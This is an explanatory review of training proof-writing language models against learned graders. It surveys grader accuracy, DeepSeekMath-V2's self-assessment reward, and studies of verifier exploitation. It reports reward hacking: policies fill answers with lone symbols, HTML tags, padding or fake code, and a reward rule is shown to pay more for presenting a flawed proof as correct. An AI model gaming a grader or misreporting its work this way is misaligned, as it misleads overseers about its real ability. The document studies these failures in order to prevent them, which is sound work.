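A grader can score well on a test without following any argument. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, using the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of human-graded proofs by language models. They wrote a rule that accepts a proof only if it contains three dashes in a row and does not contain the word "triangle". The rule was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs used dashes to separate sections.

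Mahdavi and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 grader on about 3,000 proofs from the corpus, rewarding correct verdicts. They tested it on 204 proofs from other competitions, taking the majority of five verdicts for each proof. They also compared a lenient prompt with a strict one that asks for step-by-step checking.

| Prompt | Share of accepted proofs that were correct: before, after (%) | Share of correct proofs accepted: before, after (%) |
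|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 22.9, 54.0 | 100.0, 94.6 |
| Strict | 57.6, 49.7 | 87.1, 95.8 |

Training made the choice of prompt matter much less. With the lenient prompt, the trained grader did about as well as the untrained grader did with the strict prompt, so switching to the strict prompt could have produced most of the gain without training.

A second test used solutions to hard problems with numerical answers, and half of the solutions had the right answer. With the lenient prompt, training cut the share of these right-answer solutions that the grader accepted from 67% to 17%. Among all the solutions it accepted, the share with the right answer rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, a difference within the noise. Training had made the grader far stricter but not clearly better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it had learned to notice missing justifications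 and other matters of style, and that better mathematical judgment would require harder proofs and longer training.

### Smaller graders and frontier models

A grader can be consistent without being accurate. One that accepts every proof is perfectly consistent, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) measured both qualities in GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models, without giving them reference solutions. A grader counted as consistent on a proof if it gave the same verdict three times.

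Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models differed more in consistency, by up to about 25 points. Smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 points more often than frontier models, but rejected correct proofs only 1.1 points more often. The smaller models sometimes repeated a proof's bad reasoning as their own, or supplied a missing argument and then gave the proof credit for it.

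Better prompts closed much of the gap. Naik and colleagues used a search guided by Claude Code to find a set of prompts, each targeting different faults. The final version collects 12 verdicts and accepts a proof if at least 8 are favourable. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0% on ProofBench, another set of human-graded proofs. They conclude that small models already have much of the necessary ability but don't use it reliably. The higher scores take 12 calls per proof and the baseline takes one, so a small model loses part of its cost advantage.

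Averaging repeated scores is enough to improve grading when a grader's errors vary from run to run. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared models' scores with human grades on 90 proofs. With one score per proof, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model had a correlation of 0.56 with the human grades. Averaging five scores per proof raised the correlation to 0.73. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.77 with one score per proof.

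A reference solution can close the accuracy gap between open and frontier models. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave each grader a correct solution along with the proof. The open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human pass/fail decisions on 85.1% of 200 proofs, averaged over four runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5%. Grading all 200 cost $0.32 with the open model and $32.45 with Claude. The frontier models were still better at ranking proofs by quality.

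Grayzel also combined three cheap graders on 1,000 proofs. When all three had to accept, 85.5% of the accepted proofs were good, compared with 74.4% under a majority vote. The stricter rule accepted fewer of the good proofs (77.7% against 91.2%), but it is usually safer for training because it produces fewer false positives.

### How far graders agree with experts

A grader's measured accuracy depends on who labeled the proofs. IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 proofs that experts scored from 0 to 7. Kong and colleagues had mathematicians with PhD-level training read 888 proofs to the end and separate fatal errors from repairable ones, because the first mistake in a proof is often harmless. Experts also disagree, and human graders on the Open Proof Corpus are right an estimated 90.4% of the time, so the corpus can't reliably rank graders whose accuracy is close to that.

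In a fair comparison, the human and automatic verdicts also must not influence each other. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes a protocol in which the developers finalize the grader's prompts, settings and outputs before they see any human label. Annotators don't know which model wrote a proof or how the grader judged it, and a second annotator independently labels 180 of the proofs.

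Results from the second half of 2026 vary with the difficulty of the proofs and with what the grader receives.

| Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grayzel | 200 olympiad proofs, with reference solutions | Frontier models agree with 84% to 86% of pass/fail decisions; rejecting everything gives 71.5% |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | IMO-GradingBench, without references | Balanced accuracy of 80.7% to 85.4% for four commercial models, with Claude Fable 5.1 highest |
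| Kong and colleagues | 888 university-level proofs, without references | GPT-5.5 accepts 78.9% of correct proofs and rejects 73.3% of flawed ones; Claude Opus 4.8 accepts 96.4% and rejects 37.9% |

Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts had disagreed, which makes their test harder than a random sample. The average share of flawed proofs that models rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points when a rejection also had to come with a sound explanation. Skill at writing proofs doesn't guarantee skill at grading them. On 31 shared problems, better proof writers were usually better at rejecting flawed proofs, but GPT-5.5, the best writer, also rejected many correct ones over minor issues.

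Assigning partial credit is harder than grading a proof pass or fail. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) put deliberate errors into solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They measured grading agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with larger penalties for larger disagreements. Two human experts scored 0.76. Every model scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none scored above 0.53 without them. The test has only 48 solutions, and planted errors may differ from those that models make naturally.

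A low overall error rate doesn't guarantee reliable grading on problems that a policy can't yet solve. Mahdavi and colleagues gave 48 incorrect proofs of two hard olympiad problems to GPT-5, which accepted seven. Neither providing a reference solution nor taking a majority vote over five verdicts fixed this.

Graders have been tested much less on research mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 proofs, 11 of them valid. Three standard grading methods repeatedly accepted some invalid proofs and rejected valid ones over trivial points. A stricter step-by-step grader accepted 8 of the 11 valid proofs. One of the valid proofs it rejected took reciprocals of a matrix's diagonal entries, which the stated conditions allowed to be zero. The human expert had accepted that proof by assuming, as is usual in the field, that the entries were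 positive.

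## Rewarding a proof writer with the grader's score

GRPO can train a proof writer with an imperfect grader, as long as the grader usually scores the better of two attempts higher. In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues trained a policy on contest problems they had collected, rewarding each proof with the grader's score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

The writer could repair a proof when given the faults the grader had found. But when it wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even if the grader could easily find flaws. Such a writer won't revise a bad first attempt, so Shao and colleagues added self-assessment to the reward.

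### The reward for self-assessment

After writing each proof, the writer analyses it in the grader's format and scores it. Let s be the grader's score for the proof and s′ the writer's own. Let m be a rating, from 0 to 1, of whether the faults in the writer's analysis are real and justify s′. F is the same format check as in the grader's reward.

reward = F × ( 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m )

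The grader supplies both s and m because it has also learned the meta-verifier's task. It scores the proof without reading the writer's analysis. The table gives the highest possible reward in each case, with F and m equal to 1.

| Proof | Grader's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gap, grader finds it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor gap, grader finds it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
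| Fatal flaw, grader finds it | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw, grader finds it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fatal flaw, grader misses it | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatal flaw, grader misses it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Fatal flaw, grader misses it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

When the grader is right, a writer gets a higher reward for admitting a gap than for hiding it. A writer that skips the harder half of the repunit problem gets 0.24 if it admits this and 0 if it calls the proof complete. GRPO rescales rewards within a group of attempts, so even this small reward can have a large effect. If eight attempts all fail and only one admits it, that attempt has an advantage of 2.47, the same as a single correct proof among seven failures.

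When the grader misses the flaw, the order of the rewards reverses. A wrong solution presented as correct earns the maximum, even though the writer's instructions describe it as the worst possible response, while admitting the fatal flaw earns 0.76. If seven other attempts fail, admit it and earn 0.24 each, the undetected false proof has an advantage of 2.47, and GRPO makes the seven honest attempts less likely.

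Suppose the writer has noticed a fatal flaw, and the grader accepts such proofs with probability q. The expected rewards are:

admit the flaw: 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q)

claim a perfect proof: q

When the grader has a 0.2 chance of missing the flaw (q = 0.2), admitting the flaw earns 0.34 and falsely claiming the proof is correct earns 0.20. At q = 0.7, admitting it earns 0.60 and the false claim earns 0.70. The two rewards are equal at q = 0.5, so the rule rewards admitting the flaw more only when the grader is more likely than not to catch it. In effect, the rule trains the writer to predict the grader's verdict. Both rewards also rise with q, so the writer gains by making the proof look complete, whether or not it then admits the flaw.

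Shao and colleagues don't compare this reward with one based only on the proof's score, so it isn't clear how much the self-assessment term contributed.

### Refinement and 64 readings

Self-assessment is most useful after training, when a hard problem needs more than one attempt. The writer revises its proof using the previous version and its analysis, and repeats this until it gives the proof a 1 or reaches a limit. On 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, proofs improved substantially as the limit rose from one attempt to eight. Among 32 proofs, the one the writer scored highest was also much better than the average, though DeepSeek's own grader judged the proofs in both comparisons.

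For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used a larger search.

1. The model writes 64 proofs and 64 separate analyses of each.
2. The search keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. It pairs each of these with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report faults, and the model writes a revised proof from every pair. That makes 512 new proofs.
4. The new proofs join the pool, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 analyses.

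If each reading has an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, the probability that all 64 readings miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. If the chance is only 1%, all 64 miss it 53% of the time. If the model cannot recognise the flaw, all the readings miss it, however many there are.

Repeated readings can't reduce the share of missed flaws below the share the model can't recognise. For example, if the model can't recognise 5% of flaws and finds each of the others 10% of the time per reading, one reading misses 90.5% of all flaws, 64 readings miss 5.1%, and 1,000 still miss 5.0%.

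Checking more proofs also raises the chance that the grader misses a flaw in at least one of them. If all 512 revised proofs in a round had a flaw that each reading finds 10% of the time, at least one would pass all 64 readings about 45% of the time, again assuming independence. The search would then stop and return that proof.

Requiring unanimity also means rejecting some sound proofs. A grader that wrongly faults a sound proof in 1% of readings would pass it on all 64 readings only 53% of the time. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) treats the number of readings as adjustable, since each extra reading can catch more flaws but also reject more sound proofs. Still, *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that rejecting a proof if the model finds an error in any of several readings is more efficient than having the model reason at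 greater length.

Using different prompts is one way to make a grader's readings of a proof less alike. Naik and colleagues used 12 prompts with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one prompt identified the right error, while the strictest prompt alone did so in 108. Graders tend to fill gaps in a proof themselves, and one of the prompts makes use of this by having the model repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial.

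Claude Code had refined the prompts on those same 140 proofs, so the prompts would probably catch fewer errors in other proofs. With some prompts, the grader also rejected up to 37% of correct proofs, so Naik and colleagues used a vote in their final grader. Mixing different models helped less. Mahdavi and colleagues found that averaging several judges' scores was generally no better than using the best single judge to choose among proofs.

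### Contest results

DeepSeek published its results in November 2025. Human experts judged the contest proofs, but the system's own grader judged two of the other tests.

| Test | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved (83.3% of points) | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another (73.8%) | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human scored 90 | Experts |
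| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's gold-medal Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | DeepSeek's experts |
| 91 in-house problems, one attempt per proof | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Own grader |
| IMO shortlist 2024 | Proofs improved with repeated refinement | Own grader |

The expert results are much stronger evidence than the results on the in-house problems, where the grader compared rival models with a writer trained to score well with that grader. In the contests, the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 readings, and the model usually identified real faults in the proofs it couldn't complete. This suggests that the model misses few flaws at this level, although the three contests have only 24 problems in total.

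*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese company RedNote, has since achieved a perfect score of 42 on the 2026 IMO problems. The best AI systems had scored 35 the year before. Huawei's model also got full marks, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). These scores measure the quality of the proofs, not how much a learned grader contributed to the models' training.

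Research problems are a harder test. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. About 30 experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system wrote each one. Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems, counting proofs that needed only minor revisions. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best single system solved six. The tests ran at the end of May, so they don't cover newer models and may understate what AI can now prove.

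### An open recipe with a borrowed grader

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) published a complete recipe for training a proof writer with 4 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained it with GRPO, using each proof's grade as the reward. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme of up to 7 points for each training problem, and GPT-OSS-20B, an off-the-shelf model, graded the proofs against it.

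| Model | IMO-ProofBench (%) | ProofBench (%) | IMO-AnswerBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| With a long search at test time | 56.9 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, 685B | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro judged the proofs in the first two tests. Since it had also written the marking schemes used in training, those results aren't fully independent of the reward. IMO-AnswerBench compares final answers with known ones, so a persuasive but empty argument can't raise the score. The 10-point gain on that test during reinforcement learning is the best evidence that the grader's reward improved the model's mathematics. On IMO-ProofBench, nearly all the improvement came from fine-tuning.

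The reward worked even though the grader was fairly noisy. Qu and colleagues compared the grader's scores with human grades on 438 contest solutions, after subtracting each problem's average score, as GRPO does. With the best of five prompts, the grader was off by an average of 1.21 points out of 7, so it could easily misrank two attempts that differ by a point.

QED-Nano isn't a strict replication of DeepSeekMath-V2, because it has no specially trained grader and no reward for self-assessment. No one seems to have independently tested the 0.76/0.24 reward yet. Qu and colleagues did try a version of DeepSeek's search, which raised their model's score on IMO-ProofBench from 40% to 54% but used 17 times as many tokens.

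### How flawed proofs earn credit

A member of the QED-Nano team with experience judging AI proofs checked solutions to 14 problems and found no clear sign that the model was exploiting the Gemini judge. The judge was sometimes a little generous, but its score differed sharply from the evaluator's on only one proof, a long calculation for a geometry problem from IMO 2025. The judge gave that proof 7 and the evaluator gave it 0. The proof used the letter D for a point, then for a number, and later confused that number with its square. It also contained a wrong formula and skipped a long calculation, described as "straightforward (though lengthy)".

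Qu and colleagues don't consider this deliberate hacking, since other models tried similar approaches. But if a training grader gives such a proof full marks, GRPO reinforces the skipped calculation, deliberate or not, along with the rest of the proof. The check covered the benchmark's judge but not GPT-OSS-20B, the grader used in training. For one complicated geometry proof, the evaluator simply trusted the judge's verdict.

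Abouzaid and colleagues' referees often saw gaps at the hardest point of a proof. The AI systems tended to write out routine steps in meticulous detail, then skip the difficult one by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. Most lines of such a proof are correct, so a grader swayed by the number of sound steps will overrate it.

Favoring polish can even replace correct solutions with wrong ones. When QED-Nano used DeepSeek's search on IMO-AnswerBench, its accuracy fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. The search is instructed to reject solutions that skip details, and the replacements looked more rigorous but were sometimes less accurate. The same search raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.8%, so the effect depends on the model. Training data can also encourage graders to rely on appearance. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a small classifier on numerical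 summaries of the text in the Open Proof Corpus. It matched 75% of the human verdicts, over 5 points better than Claude Sonnet 4, although it didn't work through any argument.

A strict grader may instead reject sound proofs that take an unusual route. Qu and colleagues describe their grader's best-performing prompt as rejecting solutions that deviate from the marking scheme, although its text also includes an instruction to credit valid alternatives. Naik and colleagues found that a strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points, mostly because the model rejected correct proofs. They suggest that a grader checking each step separately can miss the overall structure that makes a step valid.

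DeepSeek's rules create a related problem for research mathematics, because a proof that relies on a published result without proving it can't get full marks. This blocks invented citations, but it would also lower the scores of most normal research papers. In First Proof, one system solved a problem on random differential equations by a new route that impressed the referees. It is not known whether a learned grader would have rewarded that proof, which matters if the aim is to train models to find new arguments.

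Flaws are especially likely to survive when the writer and grader share a blind spot. One QED-Nano proof needed arctanh to be convex on the interval from −1 to 1, which requires a second derivative that is never negative. The second derivative, 2x/(1 − x²)², is negative whenever x is, but the proof mislabeled the first derivative, 1/(1 − x²), which is always positive, as the second. The verifier that missed this error was probably the system's own, because the Gemini judge and the human evaluator disagreed sharply only on the one geometry proof.

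DeepSeek's training makes the writer and grader more likely to share blind spots. The writer starts each round as a copy of the newly trained grader, the next grader inherits abilities from both, and a single model does all the writing and grading in the final search. Separate models can also share errors. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, warns that a false lemma accepted by both the proposing model and the checking model would go undetected. Agreement with experts on contest problems may not carry over to harder material, since *QEDBench* (2026) finds that model judges differ systematically from experts on university-level proofs.

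None of these examples of bad grading shows a proof writer learning to exploit its grader during training, and no published experiment appears to have measured that. As recently as November 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues knew of no public work that trained proof writers with a model as the reward.

The closest measurement is on school mathematics. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaced the exact answer check on GSM8K with a judge of 1.5 billion parameters. The judge's score rose sharply while test accuracy peaked early, and the policy began filling its answers with extra brackets and HTML tags. A larger grader with a detailed marking scheme might not reward such crude tricks, but this hasn't been shown for proofs. Testing it would require experts to grade proofs from several points in training without seeing the grader's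 scores.

### Lean as a remedy

Lean would have rejected the false claim about arctanh, however confidently it was worded, and required the missing calculation in the geometry proof. With Lean as the reward, credit depends only on whether every step follows, not on how polished the prose is or how familiar the argument is. Lean-based systems can also compete with prose provers. Shao and colleagues note that one of them, Seed-Prover, solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2.

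The weak point is that the statement Lean checks may not capture the whole problem. If someone formalized the repunit problem as "each polynomial on the list turns repunits into repunits", Lean would accept a correct proof of that statement, even though the statement omits the harder half of the problem, as the prose solution did.

A smaller slip can change the answer. Repunits are the numbers n for which 9n + 1 = 10ᵏ with k at least 1. If the formal definition allows k = 0, then 0 counts as a repunit, and the polynomials with negative j no longer qualify. One of these is

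f(x) = ( (9x + 1)²/10 − 1 ) / 9

which correctly turns 1 into 1 and 11 into 111 but turns 0 into −0.1. Lean would then reject any proof of the right answer, and a policy could earn the reward only by proving a different theorem.

Letting the policy write its own formal statements creates a new way to hack the reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes this problem in software, where models can pass a formal verifier by writing specifications too weak to capture what the program should do. A mathematical policy could similarly formalize a trivial version of the problem or add an assumption that is never true. Developers can prevent this by setting the formal statement before training and letting the policy write only the proof. Checking that statement by hand is usually much less work than checking the proof.

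Lean also gives no partial credit, so unlike a learned grader it can't rank failed attempts. For problems that have a formal statement, developers could combine the two by giving any proof that passes Lean a higher reward than the grader's maximum score. The grader would then affect only the ranking of failed attempts, but it could still reinforce a persuasive false proof when no attempt passes.

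## Testing a verifier before training against it

Suppose a policy answers 5% of its practice problems correctly, and a learned verifier accepts 95% of correct answers and 3% of wrong ones. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this verifier is 96% accurate. But among 1,000 of the policy's answers, only 50 are correct. The verifier accepts 47.5 of those on average, along with 28.5 of the 950 wrong ones, so 37.5% of the rewards go to wrong answers.

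The share depends heavily on how often the policy succeeds, even though the verifier stays the same.

| Policy's answers that are correct | Rewarded answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% | 75.8% |
| 5% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 11.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% |

The harm done by rewarding wrong answers depends on which ones the verifier accepts. Two verifiers that each accept 95% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones get the same score on the test set, but they can affect training differently. If one accepts wrong answers at random, a wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.03 and a right one 0.95, so training still favours right answers. If the wrong answers the other accepts all share a feature that it always accepts, the policy gets a reward of 1 whenever it uses that feature, which is more than it gets on average for being right.

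In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slowed learning, though they could lower final accuracy when the training budget was fixed. Errors that the policy could learn to trigger led to plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when the initial error rate was low. Gupta and Joshi consider the evidence strong only in a narrow range of settings.

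In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced both a plateau and a collapse in accuracy by adding artificial errors to an exact checker for decimal arithmetic. When the checker accepted any answer containing a certain polite opening word, the policy added the word and kept doing the arithmetic. Its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under the exact checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the name of a programming language, the policy wrote imitation code with invented output, and accuracy fell below 1%.

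A checker with a lower error rate could even produce a worse policy. When the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, the policy plateaued. A checker that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors at the start, but the policy ended up less accurate, probably because it learned to overshoot or undershoot.

### A more accurate verifier that failed

The same thing happened with a real learned verifier in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). A rule-based checker first compared the policy's answer with the known one, and a language model then reviewed the answers that the rule rejected. Only those answers needed review because the rule almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones, usually because of their format.

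A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 58.3% on six mathematics benchmarks with an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model as the reviewer, compared with 55.1% for the rule alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the reviewer to verify answers. On a fixed test set of answers that the rule had rejected, 73% of the answers the reviewer accepted were correct, up from 68% before fine-tuning, and it accepted 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%.

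The fine-tuned verifier did better on both measures, but the policy learned to exploit it, mostly by answering with single symbols or long meaningless text. After about 450 training iterations, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy's answers did not. Benchmark accuracy then collapsed. The policy's best checkpoint had averaged 58.1%, so the damage came from continuing to train. Training against the untuned verifier did not lead to this failure.

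Huang and colleagues then tested verifiers with 13 types of worthless answer. Fine-tuning raised the reviewer's acceptance of unsupported claims of authority from 22% to 35%, but lowered that of random text from 21% to 11%. Verifiers that reasoned before giving a verdict were generally easier to fool than the xVerify models, which give only a verdict. The smaller xVerify model accepted at most 0.4% of the answers in each of the six types that the paper reports in its main text.

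Test accuracy is still informative. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the training method of the same name, reports that verifiers' accuracy on its problems explained 94% of the variation in the results of 8-billion-parameter policies trained with them, and 92% for 14-billion-parameter policies. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards. It examines whether agreement with a stronger verifier predicts the policy's performance, but doesn't examine which errors cause harm.

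These results are compatible with Huang and colleagues' if accuracy separates poor verifiers from good ones but an accurate verifier can still have a single exploitable fault. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse and judges with at least 92% improved it. In another study they cite, a much more accurate verifier improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A fixed test is therefore a reasonable way to reject a verifier but isn't enough to approve one.

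### Exposure

A fault can't affect training unless the policy produces it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine how often this happens with how often the verifier accepts the result. They call the product exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the faulty pattern × share of those that the verifier accepts

Suppose each training step uses 256 answers. The policy makes an unsupported claim of authority in 2% of them, and the verifier accepts 61% of those. The exposure for this pattern is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1 rewarded answers per step. Another pattern, an empty promise of a justification, appears in 1% of answers, and the verifier accepts 90% of those, so its exposure is about 2.3. The empty promise would look like the bigger risk in a test of the verifier alone, but exposure predicts that the policy will exploit the claim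 of authority first.

Lyu and colleagues tested such predictions on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that solved mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from a judge model that compared each answer with the correct one. The 14 patterns included stray symbols, random text, false claims of correctness and instructions to the grader. The untrained policy produced them only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers added them to the examples used to fine-tune it before reinforcement learning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares among the patterns from run to run.

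Every exposure score was recorded before training. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in each of those 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure score. Ranking patterns by the verifier's false-positive rate alone identified that pattern in six runs, and ranking them by how often the policy produced them identified it in two. The policy exploited no pattern with an exposure score below 1.92.

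Six further runs each used only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors ranked them in opposite orders. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six. Two of these runs used patterns like those in the worked example, with the same acceptance rates of 61% and 90%. In both, the policy exploited the 61% pattern first, after 60 steps in one run and 50 in the other.

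All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. On problems it had solved five to seven times, it exploited nothing, even though some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4. When the verifier accepts a fake answer to a hard problem, that answer is often the only rewarded one in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. An audit that averages over easy and hard problems could therefore miss the risk on the hard ones.

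Exposure also helps explain Huang and colleagues' result. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against two reviewers, one fine-tuned and one untuned. The fine-tuned reviewer was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the untuned one. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned reviewer in all three runs and the untuned one in one of three.

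The score predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, the policy later exploited a pattern that the judge accepted more readily. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploited pattern in two repeat runs, the policy still exploited another, only 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the original.

To be reinforced, a pattern also has to be accepted more often than the policy's average answer. In one of four runs with a blocked pattern, the prediction based on exposure was wrong. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of all the policy's answers, so the pattern gained little advantage. The pattern's acceptance rate minus the average rate is a better guide to how strongly training will reinforce it.

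The evidence comes from one small policy, short answers and patterns that the researchers had planted. In the main runs, planted text made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the threshold of 1.92 may not hold elsewhere. In proofs, the pattern to measure might be skipping the hardest step by appealing to a standard argument. If 20% of a policy's proofs did this and the grader accepted 10% of them, exposure would be 5.1 at 256 proofs per step. Counting such proofs would take expert readers, and nobody has tested whether the exposure score predicts anything for proofs.

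Egashira and colleagues found that the damage an exploit does depends on how answers with the exploited pattern compare in true quality with other answers to the same problem. Exposure doesn't predict this damage. A common pattern that tends to accompany correct work usually leads to a plateau, while one that accompanies bad work can lead to collapse.

### Selection error and optimistic verifiers

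GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so it also matters how often a verifier ranks two answers in the wrong order. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, call this selection error. It is the share of answer pairs with different true quality where the verifier scores the worse answer higher, with ties counting as half. Selection error is 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.

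They also measure the average of the verifier's score minus the true score. A verifier is optimistic if this average is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. Suppose three answers have true scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3, and the verifier gives them 0.9, 1.0 and 0.3. It ranks one of the three pairs wrongly, so its selection error is 0.33, and it is optimistic by an average of 0.1.

Both measures require knowing the true quality of an answer. Arunkumar and colleagues built a task where a program can calculate it. Access rules allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data, and a language model explains the decision. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can find every minimal set of features that determines a decision. The true score combines the share of cited features that matter with the share of one of these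 minimal sets that the explanation covers.

One faulty verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. An explanation that cites every feature always passes this check, so the verifier can't detect padding. When a 4-billion-parameter policy was trained against it for 150 steps, the reported reward reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Explanations cited more features (7.5 on average, up from 6.0) but used fewer words, so checking their word count would not have revealed the problem.

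The table compares this verifier with others, including a language-model judge. Where there are two final scores, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Average bias | Final true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Are the cited features sufficient? | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Are the needed features included? | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
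| Is the stated decision right? | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Exact score with 15% random noise in the citations | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact score based on outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently, because nearly every explanation stated the right decision. The scores in a group were therefore usually equal, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy no learning signal. The verifier with outdated rules often gave the wrong score but mostly ranked answers correctly, and it did little harm.

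Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that, for a given amount of misranking that reaches the policy, optimistic verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. This figure adjusts for the share of steps that had any effect on the policy. Without the adjustment, the noisy verifier did about as much damage as optimistic ones with similar selection errors. But optimism is harder to notice in training, because the optimistic verifiers gave nearly perfect scores, while the noisy verifier's scores stayed below the policy's true quality.

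The damage was smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, a second model and several training settings. In all ten repeat runs, the sufficiency check left the policy worse than training on the exact score did, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. The difference was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment.

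The constants in their formula for predicting damage didn't replicate either. Optimistic verifiers again did more damage for a given amount of misranking, but the estimated ratio could be anywhere from 1.0 to 10.5. Changes in adapter size, numerical precision and training length didn't explain the smaller losses. Selection error is therefore useful for comparing verifiers, but it can't predict how much quality a policy will lose.

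Developers can calculate a proof grader's selection error from any set of expert-graded proofs that includes several attempts at each problem. Selection error also works for Bradley–Terry scores because it uses only their order, but the measure of optimism doesn't work for them because they have no fixed zero point. For a preference model, selection error depends on whether developers treat the raters' choices or correctness as the true ranking.

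### How audits age

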